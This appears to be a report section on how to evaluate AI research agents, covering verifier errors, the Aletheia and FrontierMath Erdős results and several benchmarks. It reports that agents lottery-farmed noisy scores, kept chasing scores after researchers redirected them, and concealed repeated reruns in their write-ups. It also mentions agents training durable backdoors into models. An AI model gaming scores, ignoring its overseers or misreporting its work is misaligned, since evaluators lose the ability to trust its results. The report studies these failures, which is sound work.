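A second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share to 62% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But if half of the false results that passed have a flaw neither verifier can detect, the share rises to only 13%. Asking the same AI model for a second opinion may therefore add little, even in a new conversation.

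### When the highest scores are mostly errors

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the highest-scoring result. Whether this works depends on whether the true value or the verifier's error has the heavier tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and calculates the average true value of the results whose score exceeds a threshold t.

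When a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is extremely large, usually just one of them is extreme. Suppose a score is the sum of a result's value and an error, where the chance that the error exceeds x is x<sup>−1.5</sup> and the chance that the value exceeds x is x<sup>−3</sup>. An error above 100 is then a thousand times as likely as a value above 100, so nearly all scores above 100 come from errors. The average value is 1.5 units across all results, about 2.1 for those that score above 10, about 1.7 for those above 100, and 1.5 again for those above 10,000, so a moderate cutoff helps but a very high one gains nothing.

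If the two exponents are swapped, so that the value has the heavier tail, a score above 100 nearly always reflects a real hit. Results scoring above 100 are worth about 300 units on average, compared with 3 for a random result.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain from selection vanishes as t grows if four conditions hold. Value and error must be independent, the average value must be finite, the error must be subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and the value's tail must be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. For power laws, the last condition means the value's tail index must exceed the error's by more than 1.

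Smaller differences produce an intermediate case. If the value has a tail index of 2 and the error one of 1.5, the share of top-scoring results that are real hits falls towards zero as t grows. But the few real hits are so valuable that the average value of the top-scoring results still rises, roughly with the square root of t. Selecting these results is therefore still worthwhile even though almost all of them are false, provided that the false ones do no harm.

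Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average value of the selected results can grow without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens if value has no upper limit and the error's tail is thinner than that of any exponential, as with a bell curve. The proof again requires error and value to be independent, which they acknowledge is probably not true in practice. For example, an ambitious result may be both more valuable and harder to judge.

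If a verifier's errors depend on the true value of the results, picking the top-scoring result can be worse than choosing at random, even if the errors average out to zero. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this with a technical example, but a simpler one shows why. Suppose half of all results are worth 1 unit each and the verifier scores them correctly. The other half are worth −1 each, and the verifier's error on them is +10 or −10 with equal probability. A random result is worth zero on average, but every result with the top score of 9 is worth −1.

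It is unclear how heavy-tailed verifiers' errors are in research. Kwa and colleagues looked at two small models that rate chatbot answers. The ratings roughly followed a bell curve in most of the tests, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the tests did not measure the errors directly, and rating a chat answer is very different from judging a scientific claim. Errors in research can be large, since one bug can make a worthless method look like a breakthrough.

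Capping scores limits how far such an error can raise a result's score. In the first example, an evaluator who capped scores at 10 and chose at random among the results that reached the cap would get 2.1 units on average, more than from choosing the highest score out of millions. But the cap also hides which hit is the largest, so it suits a first round of selection better than a final ranking.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

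Aletheia is a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. In December 2025 it attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published its failures as well as its successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, partly on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao.

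Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them. Most of the graders were not experts in the relevant fields, so they quickly narrowed the list to 27 candidates, at the risk of some mistakes, and specialists examined those. Twelve of the 212 answers had no clear grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

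| Stage | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Answered the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The first version of the study counted five new solutions, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives that number. In February, a mathematician noticed that one of the five used the same construction as a comment he had posted the previous November on the page of a closely related problem. Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data, so Feng and colleagues reclassified the solution as an independent rediscovery, leaving four new solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, also gives four.

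The number of new solutions had once been as high as nine. It fell only when earlier work was discovered, never because of an error in a proof. Of the nine correct answers that were not new, Aletheia had found five in the literature and rediscovered four. One of the rediscovered problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another, though its authors had apparently not realised that it solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia's reasoning repeatedly mentioned the sequel to that paper, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the model reproduced something from its training whose source it could not identify.

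Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a question Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of those were trivial. Usually a term was ambiguous because nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions. In some cases the database's copy of the problem was wrong, and at least once Erdős himself had misstated it. No statistical correction removes these large errors, because the proofs are valid but their value is close to zero.

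Experts also disagreed about the best result, a proof for Erdős problem 1051, which is about whether a certain infinite sum is always irrational. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original proof accepted it, but the fifth found one step too loose and could not be persuaded otherwise. Feng and colleagues instead published a proof from a different run, and one of them later verified it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

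Aletheia's rate of 4 solutions in 700 open problems is close to agent B's, but it is not a reliable measure of how often Aletheia can solve such problems. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected, and some may have been correct. "Open" in this database roughly means that at least one mathematician searched for a published solution and did not find one. The four solutions also had little value. Two answered only part of their problem, and the team's experts thought that none deserved its own research paper, though the solution to problem 1051 led to one when people and AI systems generalised it. All four count as successes if the criterion is novelty, but none is valuable enough to be a hit.

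### Lottery-farming at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied what its agents do when they compete for a score. In each project, a team of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. A test scored each submission on hidden data, but the agents could see the scores on a leaderboard, so the test was not strictly held out.

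The researchers also used check-ins, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through the work and asked the copy what it was trying to do. Another model rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent can lie in a check-in, so the submissions are stronger evidence.

In one project, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have taken over the AI safety community, and an AI judge scored their drafts. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text until it got a higher score, which is called lottery-farming. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. If the judge's noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 150 scores for the same post would be about 8 points too high.

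The researchers told the agents to return to real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. Agents also chased the score when the researchers repeated the project with a different Claude model and did not intervene. One agent that restarted with no memory of its earlier work began to collect data, but went back to chasing the score after it lost first place on the leaderboard. The researchers note that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour, since the agents could have inferred that honest research was not the point.

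Lottery-farming also occurred in a project where scores improved steadily and the researcher in charge was satisfied. The project aimed to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could infer a missing one from the others. The check-ins showed that one agent had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. Another had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor.

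Telling agents that the visible score does not matter may not stop them from seeking lucky scores. A programmer who commented on the case studies had told Claude Fable that only a separate, fully hidden test counted, yet the last 13 of its 20 submissions differed only in their random seeds.

In the most successful project, the score stopped being useful. The agents had to train a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. The researchers repeated the project with one fewer agent, and much the same happened.

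Arcadia Impact interprets this as the agents pursuing the real goal because they could no longer raise the score. This is plausible, but the projects differed in more than their scoring. The agents could easily construct a meaningful test of whether a backdoor survives further training, but an argument in a blog post has no such test. A better experiment would give the same task to two groups of agents and let only one group's score reach its maximum early.

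### What each safeguard catches

Luck, bugs, misread questions and rediscoveries require different checks. The table compares five checks, including the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests whether an agent's experiments were necessary for its result.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting winners on fresh data | Lucky scores and lottery-farming | Bugs that recur in the retest, misread questions | New data and another test for each finalist |
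| Write-ups frozen before results | Changed goals and selective reporting | Bugs, known results | Unexpected findings need a new experiment |
| Formal proof | Errors in reasoning | Misstated, trivial or already solved problems | Translating the problem and the proof |
| Expert review | Misread questions, known or unimportant results | Some subtle errors | Scarce expert time |
| Discovery Certification Protocol | Results an agent could reach without the experiments | Results known only outside the supplied material, flaws in the scoring | About a hundred extra runs or more |

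Retesting is usually the most efficient way to remove the winner's curse. In the example with 200 equal methods, the first round took 100,000 questions. Retesting the top ten on 2,000 new questions each would take 20,000 more, and the best score would then be about 1.5 points too high instead of 5.5. One final test of the winner alone would remove the remaining bias. The agents must not see the retest scores while they can still submit, or they will be able to exploit those too.

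Freezing the write-up means the agent commits to its hypothesis, analysis and success criteria before it sees the results. If an agent can choose among 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. Committing to a single analysis reduces that chance to 5%. This works only if the evaluator controls access to the results. Otherwise, the agent can run the experiment first and write its prediction afterwards.

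Formal proof would have eliminated the 137 Aletheia answers with faulty reasoning. It would not have caught the solutions that already existed, and it would have caught the proofs that answered the wrong question only if someone had first stated the right one formally. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean, which limits what an agent can build on. This gap no longer prevents serious work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published its Astra model's results on ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each.

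Expert review covers much of what formal proof misses but, as with agent B, is affordable only after a cheap first check. If each review costs $5,000 and experts make no mistakes, reviewing every result costs $1 million per hit found. Reviewing only the 543 results that passed the verifier lowers that to about $60,000 but misses five of the 50 hits.

Reviewers also need the agent's logs and code along with its paper, and storing the logs costs almost nothing. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in agents' work. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. If the model with logs and code were equally accurate on sound and flawed work, adding it after the first verifier would raise the share of accepted results that are real hits from 8% to 20%.

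The Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires the evaluator to fix the task, budget, scoring and analysis before the agent starts. The result must first beat a baseline on hidden data by a set margin. Fresh agents then run with the same model, budget, starting data and web pages, but without access to the original agent's history or to new measurements. If any of them matches the result by any valid method, the claim fails. An optional third stage gives some agents real experimental feedback and others uninformative messages, to measure how much the feedback helps.

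In two tests on real data, one on yachts and one on radar signals, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original result, so the chance that one such agent would succeed is below 4.7%, with 99% confidence. The third stage was inconclusive in both tests. Agents that could make new measurements reached the original level in 9 of 30 and 16 of 30 attempts, so even a result that passes may be hard to repeat. Ning and colleagues ran all the tests themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority.

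A valuable result can also fail the protocol. If a fresh agent could have reached the same answer by reasoning alone, the experiments were unnecessary, but the answer may still be worth a great deal. A claim can also pass when fresh agents are able to match the result but rarely do. If each has a 1% chance of matching it, all 96 will miss it 38% of the time, and the claim will pass.

Two complete audits of simpler, simulated tasks cost only $54 and $61, because the tasks were short and the models cheap. At $300 a run, auditing one result with 96 fresh agents would cost $28,800, and auditing all 543 results that passed the first verifier would cost almost $16 million. An evaluator should therefore save this audit for the few results that survive retesting and expert review.

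## What tests on unsolved research problems have shown

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. On 20 November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been settled within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

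In the same year, the research group Epoch AI gave five leading models a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the best model solved two and the other four solved none.

Both can be true partly because models improved. Epoch AI published its scores on 1 September. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That figure combines everyone's attempts, at any cost, so it is not the success rate of any one model.

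Budgets also differed. Epoch AI allowed $300 per problem to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. Binder estimates from patchy data that the computing for a successful solution costs $110 on average and the Lean version $940. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was an exception at roughly $2.7 million.

Announced results look better than test scores mainly because they are counts of successes rather than success rates. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42%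 came with a complete Lean proof. Those are about 6% and 4% of the problems attempted. The best score on Epoch AI's test, which accepted only Lean proofs, was 3%, close to OpenAI's 4%.

The match is partly a coincidence, since the problems differed and OpenAI used a model it had not released. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Readers need a description of the problems to interpret a success rate.

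### Tao's four shortcomings and a fifth

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list the four shortcomings Tao identified and add a fifth.

Tao began with reporting bias. Developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The unit distance result, for example, came from running a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August, OpenAI announced ten more advances, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra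 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed. If OpenAI tried 20 problems at $2,000 each, the ten solutions cost an average of $4,000 each, but if it tried 1,000, the average was $200,000.

Developers also often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does say that the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to $100–$1,000. But the average covers only problems the model solved, and failures can cost more. In Epoch AI's test, the two successes cost $218 and $247, and every failure used up the whole budget. An average can also hide expensive exceptions. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8,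 a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure.

Another shortcoming is that outsiders cannot tell how much people helped, since a skilled mathematician can steer a model towards a proof through unpublished prompts. In February, OpenAI tried the first set of problems from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics. The Sociable reports that OpenAI's models worked alongside expert mathematicians for a week, although the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which left less room for such help. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

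Tao's last point was contamination, where all or much of the solution was already in the literature and so in the model's training data. In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems that turned out to have been solved in print already, and Aletheia later rediscovered several other published solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that contamination is a matter of degree, ranging from copying a proof to combining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Experts may need a long time to decide where a proof falls in that range.

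Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. When one company's model proves a theorem, it is unclear whether a rival's model, or last year's, could have done the same.

Binder's ranking partly avoids reporting bias because a problem's place on the list depends on how often mathematicians mention it, not on whether an AI solved it, so unsolved problems stay visible. But the list doesn't show how many attempts each problem received, so it measures what all AI efforts achieved together rather than how likely one run is to succeed.

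### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This requirement defines a hit in advance, while Aletheia's 700 problems had no such definition. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

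Each task is a conjecture written in Lean, and the agent must prove the conjecture or its negation. The agent has no internet access, but it has Lean, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. It stops once it has succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether each step is valid. The agent can alter its own copy of Lean, but this doesn't affect the check, because only the text of the proof leaves its workspace. This is the formal proof safeguard from the previous section. Its usual weak point is that the formal statement may not match the original problem, which Bloom addressed by either choosing or reviewing the statements.

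Both successes came from a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One was problem 74, which concerns colouring infinite networks of points and lines so that joined points have different colours. In these networks, any finite part can be coloured with two colours after a few lines are removed, and the number of removals allowed grows with the size of the part. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grew, the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the number grows slowly enough. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none of the problems.

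Astra scored two but nearly scored three. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the testers calculated Astra's spending at a cheaper model's prices, and its failed attempts actually cost $545–572. When the testers recalculated, they had to exclude a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. With so few successes, counting that one borderline result would have raised the score by half.

The excluded result, on Problem 1, may also have been the most valuable. The problem is to find how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two groups of them have the same sum. Erdős posed it in 1931, at 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". A budget limit makes models comparable, but it can also exclude the most valuable results when value is heavy-tailed.

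The need to write everything in Lean probably lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance proof, the best-known AI proof of the spring. It took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. It would very likely have counted as a failure under the benchmark's rules. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. They also give no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians often regard such a result as the last word on a problem.

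### Two successes against none

Astra's two successes in 68 attempts are a rate of 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. For a model with no successes, the interval is zero to about 5%. These intervals overlap so much that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish Astra from any single other model. If two models were equally good and had two successes at random among their 136 attempts, the same model would have both successes about half the time. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small counts, therefore gives a p-value of about 0.5.

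A larger benchmark of this kind would be hard to build. By the formula for comparing hit rates, telling a 3% success rate from a 1% success rate takes about 770 problems per model, more than the number of open problems on Bloom's website.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups, and these provide better evidence that it was ahead. The table includes the original attempts.

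| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The counts below exclude the benchmark run, which first drew attention to problems 74 and 126, to avoid counting lucky first attempts. Astra then solved problem 74 in all five attempts and problem 126 in all three, each time for less than $300. Each of the other models tried each problem once and failed. If one of those models had been as good as Astra at problem 74, the single failure among their six combined attempts would have had only a 1 in 6 chance of being that model's. For problem 126 the chance is 1 in 4, so for both together it is 1 in 24. The set-ups varied, which weakens this comparison a little, but repeating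 these two problems a few times was more informative than the other 66 problems put together.

The repeats also show that Astra did not have a 3% chance on every problem. It solved two problems every time, three some of the time, and 56 others never, in 172 attempts. Its average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many problems it would solve with more attempts.

If Astra could solve a problem a third of the time, it would still fail all three attempts 30% of the time, so it could probably solve some of the 56 with more attempts. In a preliminary comparison of repeated successes, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126, but the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Separate runs of one model can therefore produce different arguments, at least on problems that are easy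 for it.

The extra solutions were expensive. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. All the attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or over $44,000 per problem. Only about $4,600 of that went on the 14 successful attempts.

### Other tests in mathematics

Tsoukalas and colleagues, working before FrontierMath Erdős, ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that an open-source project had written in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. This rate is similar to Astra's, but the achievement was smaller because the list was whatever volunteers had formalised, not problems an expert had picked for their importance.

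The count also depends on what qualifies as a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems and found that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four. For one of the others, the answer depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended. For another, the agent had settled only two of three parts. An evaluator could defend a score of nine, seven or four, and that range is wider than any plausible difference between the scores of two good agents.

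HorizonMath avoids the work of formalising proofs by posing 101 problems that ask for a concrete object, such as a formula or a construction, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. The check is fast enough to use on thousands of runs, which helps when successes are rare, but passing it doesn't always prove an answer correct. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula if its value agrees with a very precise numerical calculation, and its designers advise treating such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

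Some of these tasks may also be impossible because the required object may not exist. In a similar set of 50 problems, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, an estimated 10–40% have no solution of the required kind. If the true figure is 40%, a perfect agent would score 60%. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this problem by accepting disproofs, so an agent can still complete a task when the conjecture is false.

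Tests that require a checkable object also leave out most of mathematics. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 problems (21%) in OpenAI's October release involved counterexamples. Most of the rest had general proofs, which HorizonMath cannot test.

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have met in their own research and solved. They have not yet published the solutions, so no model can have read them. In the third round, in October, the solutions were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. Wrong answers lost marks, which encouraged systems to leave a question blank when they were unsure.

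Scores on First Proof rose quickly. In the first round, in February, publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. By June, the best model had six or seven right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer. Each round uses new problems, so some of the rise could reflect easier questions.

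Ten problems are too few to distinguish ProofCouncil from Astra alone, since two equally good systems would show a gap at least as wide as nine to seven more than half the time. Small tests can work when success is common and the difference is large, as with Astra and the Kimi system, where seven successes against none has a p-value of about 0.003.

Neither condition usually holds for hits, and First Proof can't produce a hit because its problems have already been solved. It measures whether an agent can supply the kind of result a mathematician needs in the course of their work. Astra did that 70% of the time but solved only 3% of Bloom's problems, so an agent can score well on tasks like First Proof's and still have a very low hit rate on problems like Bloom's.

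None of these tests measures whether an agent can find a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

### Inventing a training method

Machine-learning research has no equivalent of Lean. A new training method is valuable if it makes models better, and testing that requires expensive experiments with noisy results.

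InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can invent a method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours (3,000 hours on one of the processors used to train AI, or the equivalent on several), but had no internet access.

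Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that broke the rules of the task, the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

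Both agents nevertheless reported progress, which they got partly by repeating nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky result. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own, so someone who read only the write-ups would have counted two modest successes.

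InnovationEval has one target and one main attempt per model, so it provides almost no evidence about rare hits. An agent that invents something as good as SDPO in 1% of its runs would be expected to fail a single attempt, yet it could be extremely valuable. An agent with B's hit rate would need about 600 runs, or 1.8 million GPU-hours, to produce one hit.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Owen and Bye chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many other human projects from the same period presumably failed. A fair human baseline would require giving research teams the same starting point and computing budget as the agents, then counting how often a single attempt produces a comparable result. Their success rate might well be low.

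The follow-up experiments are more informative. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study, and both had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but it still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also scored below the original when the testers gave it the paper.

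A good research engineer should usually succeed at implementing a known method, so a few failures are much stronger evidence than they would be on a task where success is rare. If each of these three models had an 80% chance of matching the paper, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. An agent that cannot make a good idea work will miss hits even when it thinks of them.

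Owen and Bye call these early results and plan to repeat the test with other innovations. They also say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

### Papers graded by the people who asked the question

Many AI research questions have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests agents on such questions using what it calls shadow evaluations. The testers take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, ask an agent to answer it, and have the paper's authors review the result. The two papers mentioned earlier, which the reviewers rejected with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, came from these evaluations.

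The usual alternative is to send an agent's papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. This is a poor way to verify the agent's work. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 bad papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

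In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers had spent months on the same question, and the agents could not have found the answer online. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. It did all the engineering without help. It also proposed research directions close to the human authors' own, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality.

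The agent then gave up on its best ideas too soon. It tested them on small or artificial data sets, treated the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and dropped its most ambitious goals within about ten hours in both projects. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but it added caveats instead of changing its approach. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

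A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, showed nearly all the same problems. This makes it less likely that the original harness caused them, although the two harnesses could share weaknesses.

Three failed runs barely limit the hit rate. Even a rate of 63% remains just possible, and the runs covered only two questions. The team also spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and found that the agent dropped ideas after one weak experiment. Ambitious ideas often fail their first test, so an agent that does this is unlikely to produce a hit, and running it 600 times would mostly repeat the mistake. Based on the logs, developers could train the agent to use its whole budget or to test ideas on better data. In this respect, it is more like the unreliable agents described at the start than like B.

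Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, call their team's findings tentative. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The testers' many choices, from selecting the papers to interpreting the logs, could also have affected the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan add that because they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. Some of those collaborators could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had ideas but got stuck on their early conclusions.

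The team plans to test newer models on more papers, but it cannot review enough results to measure a low hit rate by counting hits. Each review takes days of work by someone who already knows the question well. At two days each, 600 reviews would take about five working years.

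## Judging an agent before it has produced a hit

An evaluator who has to choose a research agent this month cannot wait five working years for experts to review 600 papers. Every run, even one that produces nothing valuable, provides evidence that takes less time to collect. The evaluator can count how often the agent completes routine tasks, ask experts to rate its proposals, or look at how it chooses experiments. These measures are useful only if agents that do well on them also tend to produce more hits.

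### Predictive validity

Drug companies face the same problem, because they cannot try every molecule on patients and must choose a few based on tests in cells and animals. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) asks why drug research became less efficient while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. But the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

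Their explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how closely a test ranks candidates in order of their true value. They measure it by the correlation between test score and true value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Taking more measurements makes a test more reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when repeated, but does not make it more valid if it measures the wrong thing.

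Their model also applies to research agents. Suppose an agent writes many proposals, and one in 200 would lead to a hit if someone carried it out. A cheap screen scores them all, and the evaluator pays to carry out only the top scorers. If the score Y and the true value R follow bell curves, the share of chosen proposals that lead to a hit is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y),

where y is the lowest score the evaluator accepts and r is the lowest value that counts as a hit. Without a screen, the share is 0.5%.

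| Correlation between score and value | Hits among the best 1 in 100 | Hits among the best 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.3, generating ten times as many proposals and keeping the same number raises the share of hits from 3.2% to 5.1%. Improving the screen to a correlation of 0.4 has the same effect without extra proposals. Improving the screen helps more than generating extra proposals when the correlation starts at 0.2, but less when it starts at 0.5.

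Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they studied, and that extra testing achieved very little when the correlation was very low. When a screen is poor, improving it should therefore come before testing more.

The table also holds for lognormal values if the correlation is with the logarithm of value. When σ is 2, proposals that pass a screen with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 4.2 times the average proposal. Either improvement raises that to about 6.3 times. But if the screen's errors have a heavier tail than the true values, the highest scores may be mostly errors, as with the verifiers described earlier.

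Several weak screens may not make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of candidates are good, and each screen passes the top tenth of all candidates. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with true value requires 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two screens with correlations of 0.7 require 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 require 70. In both cases, a smaller share of what passes is good than with the single screen. Adding a second screen can lower that share if it mostly agrees with the first and is only weakly correlated with true value. An evaluator who adds another AI judge because it agrees with the existing one may be making this mistake.

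Scannell and Bosley hypothesize, but do not prove, that predictive validity fell because the best disease models led to good treatments, and companies then moved on to diseases with worse models. Something similar could happen with research agents if they first use up the problems on which cheap tests work well.

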